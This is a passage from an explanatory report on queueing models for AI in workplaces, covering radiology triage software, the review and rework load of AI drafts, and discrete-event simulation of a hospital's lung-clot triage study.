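- a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the space around the brain

Both kinds of bleeding show up on CT scans without dye, which make up 70% of the list. For this example, Mastrianni and colleagues ranked the blocked artery as most urgent, then the subarachnoid haemorrhage, then the subdural. One AI tool looks for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhages, but none looks for subarachnoid haemorrhages.

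The hospital also has to choose a priority rule. Under a pooled rule, all flagged scans join one fast queue in order of arrival. Under a ranked rule, scans flagged for a blocked artery go ahead of scans flagged for a subdural haemorrhage. The table applies the model's formulas to the paper's inputs, with one radiologist, 30-minute readings and a utilisation of 0.8. If all scans were read in order of arrival, every patient would wait 120 minutes on average.

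| Change in mean wait (minutes) | Blocked artery | Subdural haemorrhage | Subarachnoid haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artery tool only | −109 | +7 | +7 |
| Both tools, pooled rule | −102 | −104 | +24 |
| Both tools, ranked rule | −107 | −102 | +24 |

Adding the second tool makes the wait much shorter for patients with a subdural haemorrhage and a few minutes longer for patients with a blocked artery. The ranked rule removes most of that added delay. It adds less than two minutes to each subdural patient's wait, because about three times as many scans are flagged for subdural haemorrhage as for a blocked artery, so the delay is spread over more patients.

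Every arrangement makes patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait longer, and each tool the hospital adds lengthens their wait further. With both tools they wait about 144 minutes, while patients with a subdural haemorrhage, which is less urgent, wait 16 to 18 minutes. The reading order depends on which products the hospital bought, and it contradicts the hospital's ranking of urgency. Changing the priority rule doesn't help, because it only reorders the scans that a tool has flagged.

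The size of this delay is illustrative. Mastrianni and colleagues found no published accuracy figures for subdural haemorrhage alone, so they used the average for products that detect bleeding inside the skull in general. Such a product would normally flag many subarachnoid haemorrhages too. But every triage product leaves out some urgent conditions, and the calculation applies to those.

An inaccurate tool can help patients whose condition it does not target. As Mastrianni and colleagues lowered the cut-off of the subdural tool, the tool raised more false alarms, some of them on scans with a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhages eventually began to save time, while the subdural group saved less. An evaluator who looked only at the disease each tool targets would miss both effects.

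The team checked the formulas against simulations, including a list with nine diseases and four tools, and most results agreed to within 10%. This agreement shows that the mathematics is right, but it doesn't establish that hospitals behave this way. Nobody has yet tested the multi-disease model on clinical data, since that would require knowing every condition on a reading list and when the radiologist opened each scan. The model also assumes that the tools make their errors independently, but a blurred scan might cause two of them to err at once.

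### Learning the priority instead of the diagnosis

These tools give a diagnostic result, and the hospital uses it to set the patient's place in the queue. In *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing*, Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem propose training the AI to assign a priority level directly from the image, without a diagnosis in between. During training, a mistake counts for more when making the wrong patient wait has worse consequences.

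Ranking X-rays by the expected harm of waiting can work better than ranking them by the most likely diagnosis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each minute of waiting does 10 units of harm to a patient with a collapsed lung, 3 to one with pneumonia and 1 to a healthy one. One X-ray has a 40% chance of showing a collapsed lung and a 60% chance of showing nothing wrong. Another certainly shows pneumonia. A system that ranks by the most likely diagnosis labels the first patient healthy and puts the pneumonia patient ahead. But each minute the first patient waits does 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 units of harm on average, more than the 3 for pneumonia. If each reading takes 10 minutes, reading the uncertain X-ray first causes 30 units of harm from waiting, and reading it second causes 46 on average.

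The diagnosis-first system performs worse because it discards its uncertainty about the diagnosis. The researchers found that the two approaches perform equally well only when the diagnosis is always right, since there is then no uncertainty to discard. They also compared the approaches on 112,120 chest X-rays, according to Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026). Clinicians ranked the urgency of 13 lung conditions, and an image-recognition model sorted the X-rays into four queues from critical to routine. In a simulated radiology department, total waiting costs were more than 30% lower with the direct approach.

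That figure compares two kinds of AI triage, so it doesn't show the gain over reading in order of arrival. It also measures cost, which weights urgent patients more heavily, so a 30% lower cost doesn't necessarily mean shorter waits on average. If all X-rays take equally long to read, the direct approach, like the other, can only shift waiting time between patients. The result also depends on the clinicians' urgency ranking. A hospital with different priorities would need to retrain the model or at least check that its ranking still made sense.

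A less drastic change is to keep the diagnosis but use its probability. Baruah and Rathore (2026), in *Translating Classifier Scores into Clinical Impact*, ordered head CT scans by the estimated probability of bleeding instead of a yes-or-no flag. They first calibrated the estimates, so that about 30% of the scans given a probability of 30% do show bleeding. In their simulations, scans with bleeding were read much sooner, with minimal delay to the rest. The method still covers only one condition, so it doesn't solve the problem of the subarachnoid haemorrhages. However, doctors can check a probability of bleeding against the final diagnosis, which is harder to do with a bare priority level.

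### Testing the assumptions

The worked example assumes that scans arrive at random, reading times follow an exponential distribution, radiologists respond to flags immediately, and the AI does not change reading speed.

The assumption that scans arrive at random fits hospital data well. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 527,000 records from an academic hospital. The gaps between scans closely matched the pattern that random arrival would produce, with an average R² of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect fit. Scans came every 2.2 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times. In the same study, the model's predictions also agreed with the observed time savings.

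Reading times fitted less well. The average R² was 0.997 for scans outside the AI's scope but 0.72 for scans with a blood clot in the lung, the condition the AI looked for. Few residents had read many of these scans, which may explain the poor fit. The system also recorded only when a radiologist closed a case, so the researchers used the time between closures as the reading time. The saving depends on how reading times are distributed. If every reading took exactly 10 minutes and radiologists finished their current scan before turning to a flagged one, the saving in the worked example would be about 14 minutes.

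The fixed 40-minute average requires equal reading times, which the same data cast doubt on. Scans with a clot took 12.1 minutes on average, and scans outside the AI's scope took 6.1. Putting slow cases first lengthens the average wait, because more patients wait behind each one. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) calculates that at a utilisation of 0.8, giving priority to short jobs instead cuts the average time in the system from 5 service times to 2.9, although long jobs then take 10.2 instead of 6.5. An AI that predicted reading time could therefore reduce total waiting, but an AI that predicts disease would do so only if the scans it flagged happened to be quicker to read.

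#### Immediate interruption

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the scan they are reading before turning to a flagged one. They assume that radiologists interrupt their reading because this gives the software the greatest benefit. If the radiologist finishes first, a flagged scan in the worked example waits 9.5 minutes instead of 1.8, and the saving for diseased patients drops from 35.8 minutes to 28.6. Mastrianni and colleagues also found that the saving at this utilisation is about 1.25 times as large with interruption as without it. The relative difference is larger in a quiet department. At a utilisation of 0.3, finishing first cuts the saving from 3.4 minutes to 1.0, because the scan being read is often the only one ahead of the flagged scan.

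Both versions assume that the radiologist acts on the flag. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review of 38 studies by Momin and colleagues, which found that software that reordered the worklist cut turnaround time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for software that only displayed a notification. A hospital that buys notification-only software should not expect the savings in the tables above. Interruptions may also add reading time that the model does not include, since a radiologist who returns to a half-read scan may need to look at parts of it again.

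#### Unchanged reading speed

The results are most sensitive to the assumption about reading speed, because a small change affects everyone on a busy list. Suppose the AI's marks add one minute to each 10-minute reading in the worked example. Utilisation rises from 0.8 to 0.88. Diseased patients wait 7 minutes instead of 4, still well below the original 40, but disease-free patients wait 89 minutes instead of 44. If the marks instead save one minute per reading, the mean wait over all patients falls from 40 minutes to 23.

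In German breast screening, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones and 99 seconds on those for which the AI raised a safety alert, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Normal examinations are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the group without AI, so these figures don't show how much of the difference the tags caused.

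Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, had eight radiologists in Singapore report 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and then, after a break of at least four weeks, report them again with an AI-sorted list and AI-drafted findings. The median time to write a report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Mean turnaround time, measured from the start of the reporting session, fell from 711 minutes to 42 for critical X-rays and from 826 to 88 for normal ones. Reordering alone could not have helped both groups, so the gain for normal X-rays must have come from faster work or another difference between the sessions.

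The mean time per report fell by 77%, but mean turnaround fell by 91%. If the radiologists had read straight through the same list both times, the two would have fallen by about the same proportion, so there were probably other differences. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that the AI system also removed administrative delays, but could not separate its effects. The radiologists had to use the drafting tool, and they were seeing every X-ray for the second time. The paper also cites a randomised trial on chest X-rays that found no significant difference in efficiency with AI, and a study of prostate scans in which the work took longer.

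A hospital can time a few dozen of its own readings with the AI's marks visible and a few dozen without, rather than rely on any of these studies. At a utilisation of 0.8, a difference of one minute per scan matters more to the average patient than any improvement in the accuracy of the flags.

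## Calculating the load from checking and correcting AI drafts

When AI writes the first draft of a report, a reply to a patient or a code change, it changes how much work each case takes, whereas triage software changes the order in which staff handle cases.

The first section introduced Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model of AI drafting. They derived their results mathematically and illustrated them with invented numbers and simulations. None of the results comes from observing a real team.

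### Human time per case

The model counts all the staff time that a case uses, including work that comes back after the case seemed finished:

human time with AI = review time + rework time if an error escapes

In the main example, a review takes 30 minutes and 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses. Each missed error causes an average of 140 minutes of rework. The mean human time is therefore 30 + 0.15 × 140 = 51 minutes. The same work takes 60 minutes by hand, so AI saves 15% of the time. The saving is uneven, because 85 of every 100 cases take 30 minutes and the other 15 take almost three hours on average.

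Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a longer review catches more errors, that each extra minute catches fewer than the one before, and that some errors may stay hidden however long the review lasts. Their model has no separate term for correcting the errors that the reviewer catches, so an analyst who uses it should count correction time as review time.

### Why rare long cases lengthen the queue

The mean wait is:

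W = λq / (2C(C − λm))

- λ is the arrival rate, in cases per hour.
- C is the team's capacity, in hours of human work per hour.
- m is the mean human time per case, in hours.
- q is the mean square of the human time. To get it, the analyst squares the time each case takes and averages the squares.

Squaring gives long cases a lot of weight. If one team's ten cases take an hour each, the mean and the mean square are both 1. If a second team has nine cases that take half an hour and one that takes five and a half hours, the mean is still 1 but the mean square is 3.25. With the same arrivals and capacity, the second team's customers wait 3.25 times as long.

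The square appears because a longer case delays more cases and delays each one for longer. If a case takes ten times as long, ten times as many new cases will arrive while someone is working on it, and each of them will wait ten times as long, on average, for it to finish.

The formula comes from adding up the work a new case must wait for. When C = 1, meaning one person's full attention, the work remaining on the current case averages λq/2 hours, counting zero when the person is idle. By Little's law, an average of λW cases are already waiting, and each needs m hours on average. So W = λq/2 + λWm, and solving for W gives the formula. If human times follow an exponential distribution, it reduces to the formula in the first section.

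The squared coefficient of variation measures how widely times vary between cases. It is the variance divided by the square of the mean, m. It equals 0 when every case takes the same time and 1 when the times follow an exponential distribution. The mean of the squared times is m² × (1 + squared coefficient of variation).

### Waiting time and turnaround time

In the main example, manual work has a mean of 1 hour and a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10, so q is 1.10. AI-assisted work has a mean of 0.85 hours and a squared coefficient of variation of 1.25, so q is 1.63. The table applies the formula with C = 1 and shows all times in minutes. Turnaround time with AI includes any rework.

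| Cases per hour | Wait, manual | Wait, with AI | Turnaround, manual | Turnaround, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.6 | 74.1 | 70.6 |
| 0.5 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| 0.6 | 49.5 | 59.7 | 109.5 | 110.7 |
| 0.7 | 77.0 | 84.3 | 137.0 | 135.3 |
| 0.9 | 297.0 | 186.8 | 357.0 | 237.8 |

At 0.5 cases an hour, AI raises the mean wait from 0.55 to 0.71 hours, even though it reduces the mean work per case by 15%. At 0.9 cases an hour, it cuts the mean wait from 4.95 to 3.11 hours, because the team is so close to full load that lowering utilisation from 0.9 to 0.77 matters more than the extra variability. The waits with and without AI are equal at about 0.76 cases an hour. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI can speed up the average task and still slow down the workflow.

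The slowdown almost disappears if the working time is added to the wait. AI lengthens this total turnaround only at between about 0.48 and 0.67 cases an hour, and then by at most about a minute on a total of an hour and a half to two hours. Most people who send in a claim or a support request care about when they get an answer, not whether the delay came before or after someone opened the file.

An evaluator also has to decide in advance whether a case ends when the customer first gets an answer or when the customer gets a correct one. At 0.5 cases an hour, customers get the reviewed draft after about 72 minutes (42 waiting and 30 in review), compared with 93 minutes for manual work, but 15% of them get a draft with an error that will need fixing later.

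### How far the example depends on its assumptions

The formula assumes that the reviewer discovers a missed error immediately and fixes it before opening another case. In practice, a faulty claim may come back weeks later and rejoin the queue. If such returns arrive at random, each case contributes to q the square of its review time plus the square of any rework time, which is less than the square of the two combined. The wait at 0.5 cases an hour is then about 33 minutes, practically the same as for manual work, though cases that come back wait twice.

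The manual work in the example is also unusually uniform. In another illustration, Bartolucci and Vivo give manual work a squared coefficient of variation of 0.5 instead of 0.10. If the example used 0.5 and kept the same AI figures, AI would shorten the wait at any load above 0.36 cases an hour. Real professional work can vary far more. For the OpenAI benchmark *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 220 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. Completion times averaged 9.5 hours with a standard deviation of 13.8 hours, which gives a squared coefficient of variation of about 2.1. The times for a single team's tasks would vary less, but the figure would probably still be above 0.10.

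Clustered arrivals may help AI too. Bartolucci and Vivo expect the slowdown to be worse when cases come in bursts, but the approximation they give for bursty arrivals points the other way in this example. If the gaps between arrivals have a squared coefficient of variation of 3 instead of 1, the wait at 0.5 cases an hour is about 93 minutes for manual work and 80 with AI. Bursts lengthen both waits, and they do more harm to the team with less slack. (The approximation is most accurate near full load, so these figures are rough.)

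The model also treats a team of five as one person who works five times as fast, so one long repair blocks every other case. In a real team, the other four people would keep working. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest reading C as the capacity of whichever small group does the reviewing, such as a few senior engineers. The simplification matters less for a group of one or two.

Evidence on whether AI makes working times more variable is still limited and mixed. *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026) found that developers building app screens with AI were faster and that their times varied less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a re-analysis of 246 coding tasks from an earlier randomised trial, found that times varied slightly more with AI. In the Singapore chest X-ray study, Sridharan and colleagues found that the middle half of reporting times ran from 1 to 4 minutes without AI and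 from 13 to 67 seconds with it. The spread was much smaller in minutes, but slightly larger relative to the median. None of these figures covers errors that surfaced after the work was finished, which are the source of the model's long cases.

### Why busy reviewers check fewer drafts

So far every draft has had the same 30-minute review. Experienced reviewers adjust the time to the draft, and give more of it to one with vague citations or a missing calculation. Bartolucci and Vivo ask how long a reviewer should spend on a draft that seems to have a probability π of containing an error. The reviewer chooses the review time r that minimises:

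θr + Kπe^(−κr)

Here θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time, K is the loss from an escaped error and κ measures how quickly review finds errors. The first term is the cost of reviewing and the second is the expected loss from an error that gets through. The solution has a threshold:

review the draft only if π > θ / (κK)

Above the threshold, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ), so it grows with the logarithm of the risk.

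Suppose that κ is 2, so a reviewer finds 86% of errors in an hour, and that an escaped error does as much harm as losing 10 hours of a reviewer's time in a quiet week. The threshold is then 5%. In a busy week, each hour of review delays many other cases and might do four times as much harm, which raises the threshold to 20%. A draft with a 30% chance of error gets 54 minutes of review in the quiet week and 12 in the busy one. The chance that an error remains after the optimal amount of review equals the threshold, so it also rises from 5% to 20%.

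Reviewers in this calculation let more errors through because checking one draft delays the others, not because they are lazy or overconfident. The cost θ depends on the queue, and review adds to the queue, so Bartolucci and Vivo solve for the cost and the queue together. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers let through drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error.

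This result assumes that reviewers know the risk of each draft and count the whole loss from an error that gets through, including the loss to customers. A reviewer whose manager tracks only the length of the queue would check even less. A later section covers how an organisation can choose which of an AI agent's cases to review.

Lijo derives a related result for someone checking drafts without a queue. Suppose that finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it is as bad as losing 600 minutes. The best policy then lets errors through in about 0.85% of cases, whatever the AI's accuracy, until the AI's error rate drops below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the reviewer checks each draft for less time.

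These results are also derived, but some observations fit them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application. In the evidence it cites, promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. No AI was involved, and a promotion may change more than time pressure. In interviews for *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), participants in hackathons (short programming contests) said they preferred to review AI code in small pieces but accepted larger, less examined contributions when time was short.

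In the most direct test, Lijo had an AI model, rather than a person, check financial briefs drafted by another model, with a stated cost for each check and each missed error. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but 96% of reviews checked either none or all of the nine figures, so checking did not increase gradually as it does in the formula. When 30% of drafts had an error but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%, errors got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Human reviewers may respond less mechanically to a number in their instructions, but they also need an estimate of the risk.

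### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

In an overloaded team the queue keeps growing, so the formula for the mean wait no longer applies. Bartolucci and Vivo give a formula for each of the two conditions under which AI can bring the load below capacity. Each AI-assisted case has to take less human time than a manual one:

review time + probability that an error escapes × mean rework time < manual time

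The team also has to send enough cases through the AI. If m(manual) and m(AI) are the mean human times, the share of cases sent to the AI has to exceed:

(λ × m(manual) − C) / (λ × (m(manual) − m(AI)))

In the main example, a team that can handle 1 case an hour without AI receives 1.1 cases an hour. To keep the queue from growing, it would have to use AI for more than 61% of them. Above about 1.18 cases an hour, the queue would grow even if the team used AI for every case. A stable queue can still have long waits. At 1.1 cases an hour with AI on every case, the mean wait is almost 14 hours.

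The saving is also fragile. If 22% of drafts had an escaped error instead of 15%, the AI-assisted work would take longer than manual work. Because the saving is only 15%, an 18% rise in incoming requests would use up the freed capacity in a team that was just keeping up. Such a rise is plausible if AI makes requests easier to write. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that AI can increase the number of outputs to review much faster than an organisation can train reviewers.

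#### Applying the condition to real tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues provide figures for a similar test. Professionals reported that the 220 tasks took 404 minutes on average by hand, and graders took 109 minutes to assess an AI's attempt. If a rejected attempt has to be redone from scratch, AI saves time only if:

share of attempts accepted > review time / manual time

That works out at 27%, ignoring the few minutes the AI needs. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an attempt as accepted if the grader preferred it to the professional's own work. GPT-4o met that standard 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the professionals to 0.87 times their normal speed. GPT-5 met it 39% of the time and would have raised their speed to 1.12 times normal. Leaving out the time spent reviewing and redoing its work, GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals.

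These speeds are calculated, since nobody timed a professional using the AI in this way. The acceptance rule is also harsh, because when other experts re-examined the work GPT-5 had lost on, they most often called it acceptable but weaker than the human version. Lijo calculates that if rejected attempts took no time to fix, the speedup would be 3.56 times, so the true figure for GPT-5 lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Newer models fail less often, which moves the result towards the top of that range. But even a perfect, instant model could not push the speedup past 3.7 while an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, so it leaves out rework on errors found later.

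Lijo uses an experiment with management consultants to show how much missed errors can matter. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave the consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. AI saved 11.5 minutes per problem but added 24.5 wrong answers per 100. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47, so the consultants lost time by using AI if a wrong answer leads to more than 47 minutes of later work.

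Who does the rework also matters. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, a team that passes its escaped errors to another department spends only 30 minutes on each case and seems to have halved its workload, but the organisation as a whole still spends 51 minutes per case.

### Measured review and correction times

Studies of doctors who edit AI drafts have mostly found that this saves little or no time. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomised eye doctors in Kyoto to write documents for six simulated patients by hand or to edit AI drafts. Seventeen doctors completed the trial. With AI, discharge summaries took 59 seconds less (confidence interval 151 seconds less to 32 more), and referral letters took 53 seconds more (7 seconds less to 113 more).

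Without AI, a summary took about seven minutes and a referral about three, so a draft could save less time on the referral. The doctors also always wrote the summary first, and those working without AI may have known the case well enough by then to write the referral quickly. The edited drafts scored higher than the documents written without AI on most measures of quality, and the unedited drafts scored lowest. The drafts came from a small AI model from early 2025, so a current model's drafts might need less editing.

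Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. When clinicians kept a substantial part of the draft, the median writing time was 74 seconds, compared with 88 without a draft, but the time before they started writing was 53 seconds, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. When they opened the draft and then discarded most of it, the total was 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to use the drafts, so the messages in each group may have differed.

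The researchers left out the longest reading and writing times, about 4% of messages in each case, because those probably included interruptions. This is reasonable for describing a typical reply, but it also removes the cases that contribute most to q, so a hospital could not use these figures to calculate waiting times.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that their burden was lighter. Larger savings are possible where a finished document needs only a quick look. In Singapore, the median time to report a normal chest X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds, though the reservations in the previous section about that study's design apply here. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*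 found different results at two Beijing hospitals. After two years, AI had cut the time to draft a report by 2.7 minutes at one hospital, relative to the trend for other scans, but there was no clear change at the other.

As with waiting and turnaround, the result can depend on which time a study measures. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied emergency doctors who used AI for some of their notes. Their median editing time showed no clear difference, at 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. But they finished their notes hours earlier with AI because they started them sooner.

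METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, roughly estimated in its *Research Update* (2025) that code changes written by an early-2025 AI agent would need an average of 42 minutes of fixing before a project could accept them. The original developers had taken 78 minutes to do the whole job. Today's agents are much better, and a later section covers field evidence from software teams.

All these clinical studies stop timing when the doctor finishes the document, so they measure review and correction but not rework. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, offers some evidence on how many errors escape checking. It cites a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but does not report the time later lost to the remaining errors.

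A team can measure this by labeling each correction, complaint or reopened case with the original case's number and adding up the staff time under that number. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the 15% of cases with rework account for 87% of q. If the team stopped timing each case after the review, the formula would give a mean wait of 5 minutes at 0.5 cases an hour, instead of the model's actual 42 minutes.

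## Simulating the workflow before deployment

The formulas in the last two sections assume that cases arrive at a constant average rate and that the same number of staff work on one queue all day. Where those assumptions fail, an analyst can use discrete-event simulation, a computer model that follows individual cases, event by event, as they wait in queues and staff handle them. The analyst can run it with and without the AI before anyone installs the software.

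### When formulas no longer suffice

Suppose a radiologist reads 6 scans an hour. From 8 a.m. to noon, 8 scans arrive each hour, and from noon to 4 p.m. only 3 do. The backlog grows by about 2 scans an hour in the morning, so a scan that arrives at noon has about 8 ahead of it and waits about 80 minutes. The backlog is gone by about 2:40 p.m. Average utilisation is 0.92, for which the one-server formula gives a mean wait of 110 minutes, a figure that doesn't describe any part of this day.

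If a colleague helped from 10 to 11, the backlog would disappear by 11, and only about 2 scans would be waiting at noon. A hospital considering buying triage software should compare it with a change like this, which requires a model that includes the time of day and the staff rota.

Formulas also work poorly when several steps share staff. If the radiologist who reads scans also performs biopsies, each extra biopsy the AI prompts takes time away from reading. Analysts can also simulate whole pathways. *Methods for analysing patient flow between care settings*, a systematic review, found six discrete-event simulations that followed patients between organisations, such as community health centres and general hospitals.

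Even a single reading list can be too complicated for formulas. Under the ranked rule with interruptions, the formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues derived work only for one radiologist who needs the same average time for every kind of scan. Their simulation has neither restriction. When they let reading times differ under the pooled rule, most formula results stayed within 5% of the simulation, but for one group of patients the gap reached 25%, or about 5 minutes on a 20-minute delay.

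A simulation also records every wait, including the longest. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated a German university hospital's worklist because they were concerned that urgent X-rays missed by the AI might wait dangerously long at the end of the list. An analyst can use a simulation to test a safeguard, such as moving any X-ray to the front after a maximum wait.

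### How a simulation works

The program keeps a list of future events, such as "scan arrives" and "radiologist finishes". It jumps to the earliest event, updates the queue and the staff, schedules any events that follow, and moves to the next one. Mastrianni and colleagues send a copy of each simulated scan through two queues, one with AI and one without, so any difference in waiting time comes from the AI rather than from a busier day.

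The table follows four invented scans through two such lists. The radiologist finishes the current scan before turning to a flagged one.

| Scan | Arrives | Reading time (minutes) | Flagged | Starts without AI | Starts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 12 | No | 9:00 | 9:00 |
| B | 9:03 | 6 | No | 9:12 | 9:20 |
| C | 9:05 | 8 | Yes | 9:18 | 9:12 |
| D | 9:10 | 5 | No | 9:26 | 9:26 |

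Scan C starts 6 minutes earlier and scan B starts 8 minutes later. The total wait rises by 2 minutes because C takes longer to read than B. A real simulation repeats this for many thousands of scans, with arrival and reading times drawn at random from distributions that match the hospital's records.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Define the events and rules. The analyst turns the process map into a list of cases, tasks, staff and queues, and states who may do what and in which order. The rules should cover interruptions, breaks and what happens to unfinished cases at the end of a shift.
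2. Estimate the inputs from timestamps. These include arrivals for each hour of the week, the spread of working times for each kind of case, and the rota. An average working time isn't enough, because rare long cases cause much of the waiting.
3. Reproduce the present process. The analyst sets up the model with data from some months and compares its waits with those in other months, including the slowest tenth and the busiest hours. If simulated waits are much too short, the model probably leaves out a delay.
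4. Add the AI by changing only what it would change, such as the order of the list or the time each case takes.
5. Vary the uncertain inputs, one at a time and together, to find out which of them could reverse the conclusion.
6. Write down the predicted result and its range before launch. Otherwise the analyst may adjust the inputs, even unintentionally, until the model agrees with what happened.

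Chance affects each run of a simulation, so the analyst has to repeat the run and report how much the results vary. A simulation of a department that never closes also needs a warm-up period, because it starts with no cases waiting. The first cases hardly wait, so the analyst should exclude them from the results.

### Predicting the effect of AI triage for lung clots

The University of Chicago study by Thompson and colleagues, discussed in the section on prioritisation, is one of the few to compare a simulation with what happened after a hospital introduced AI. The hospital used BriefCase, which looks for blood clots in the lungs on one type of chest CT scan and moves suspicious scans up the radiologists' reading list. It has a reported sensitivity of 90.6% and specificity of 89.9%.

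The team collected 16,579 of these scans from January 2018 to April 2022 and kept 11,252, with 4,694 from before the AI was introduced and 6,558 from after. Clots appeared in 1,683. The team measured turnaround time from the end of the scan to the first preliminary report.

#### Where the inputs came from

The radiologists also read many scans that the AI does not check, so the team used 527,234 entries from the hospital's image archive to cover the whole reading list. Scans with a clot made up 15% of the chest scans but only 0.3% of that list.

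The researchers inferred reading times from the gaps between closed cases. They used data only from residents (doctors in specialist training), because senior radiologists often do other work between scans. They also left out gaps longer than an hour, and days when a resident closed fewer than 30 cases.

The team could not tell from timestamps how many radiologists were available. Radiologists at the hospital said three or four were usually on site to read these scans, so the team ran the model with two to five radiologists. For each setting, they ran 100 simulations of 100,000 patients.

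#### Predictions and results

The predictions in the table assume three radiologists. The turnaround times are means for scans with a clot, in minutes.

| | Before AI | After AI | Observed saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 22.2 (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 | 42.0 | 2.8 (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 |

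As predicted, the AI saved time when the department was busy but made no clear saving when it was quieter. During working hours, the longest waits shrank most. Before the AI, one clot scan in forty took more than 425 minutes, and afterwards one in forty took more than 199 minutes.

The agreement on the number of minutes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the confidence intervals are wide. A prediction of 10 minutes for working hours would also have fallen inside the interval. The team made the calculation after the AI was in use, so it was not a forecast in the sense of step 6.

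#### One radiologist more or fewer

The next table shows the mean wait without AI, calculated from the study's inputs with the standard queueing formula for several servers. This wait is roughly the most that prioritisation could save.

| Period | Radiologists | Utilisation | Mean wait without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 2 | 1.42 | The queue keeps growing |
| Working hours | 3 | 0.95 | 35 minutes |
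| Working hours | 4 | 0.71 | 2 minutes |
| Off-hours | 2 | 0.97 | 89 minutes |
| Off-hours | 3 | 0.64 | 2 minutes |

The AI could barely shorten waits if a fourth radiologist were on duty during working hours, because there would be almost no wait. It would save much more time off-hours with only two radiologists, nearly an hour by Thompson and colleagues' estimate if scans arrived slightly less often than they did. Whether the same software looked useful in the same hospital would therefore depend on whether one more person was at work.

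They suggest that such differences explain why earlier studies of AI triage for lung clots disagree. Batra and colleagues reported a significant saving of 12 minutes, Schmuelling and colleagues a non-significant saving of 7 minutes, and Rothenberg and colleagues a non-significant saving of about 8 minutes (from 52.1 to 44.0). Differences in workload could produce these results, but so could chance, since the savings are not far apart.

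Workload better explains the larger contrast among studies of clots found by accident on scans done for other reasons. Topff and colleagues reported that the median time to a report fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while Savage and colleagues found no significant change. Reordering such scans can save days only at a hospital where they wait for days. Testing this explanation properly would require data on each hospital's utilisation.

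#### Weaknesses of the study

The number of radiologists was an assumption, and the result depends on it more than on anything the team measured. By the formula, adding a fourth radiologist in working hours would cut the mean wait by about 33 minutes, so extra staff could explain the 22-minute saving that the study observed. The study compared one period with a later one, a design whose biases the next section covers, and its timestamps did not show whether staffing had changed between them.

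The reading times matter almost as much. A gap between closures includes any time the resident spent waiting for the next scan, so it may overstate the reading time. If the true times were 10% shorter, utilisation in working hours would be 0.85 instead of 0.95, and the mean wait would be about 9 minutes instead of 35. The published range for the predicted saving, 23.2 to 38.1 minutes, covers only chance differences between simulation runs with the same inputs, not the uncertainty in the reading times.

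Thompson and colleagues excluded 5,327 scans, almost a third of the total, because their turnaround times were negative. Staff entered each scan's end time by hand, and if they did so late, the recorded end could fall after the report. The researchers argue that the exclusions hardly affect the difference between the periods, because they applied the same rule to both. But a late entry is more likely to produce a negative time when the report was quick. If the AI led to more quick reports, the exclusions removed more of the scans it had helped speed up, and the true time saving was larger than observed.

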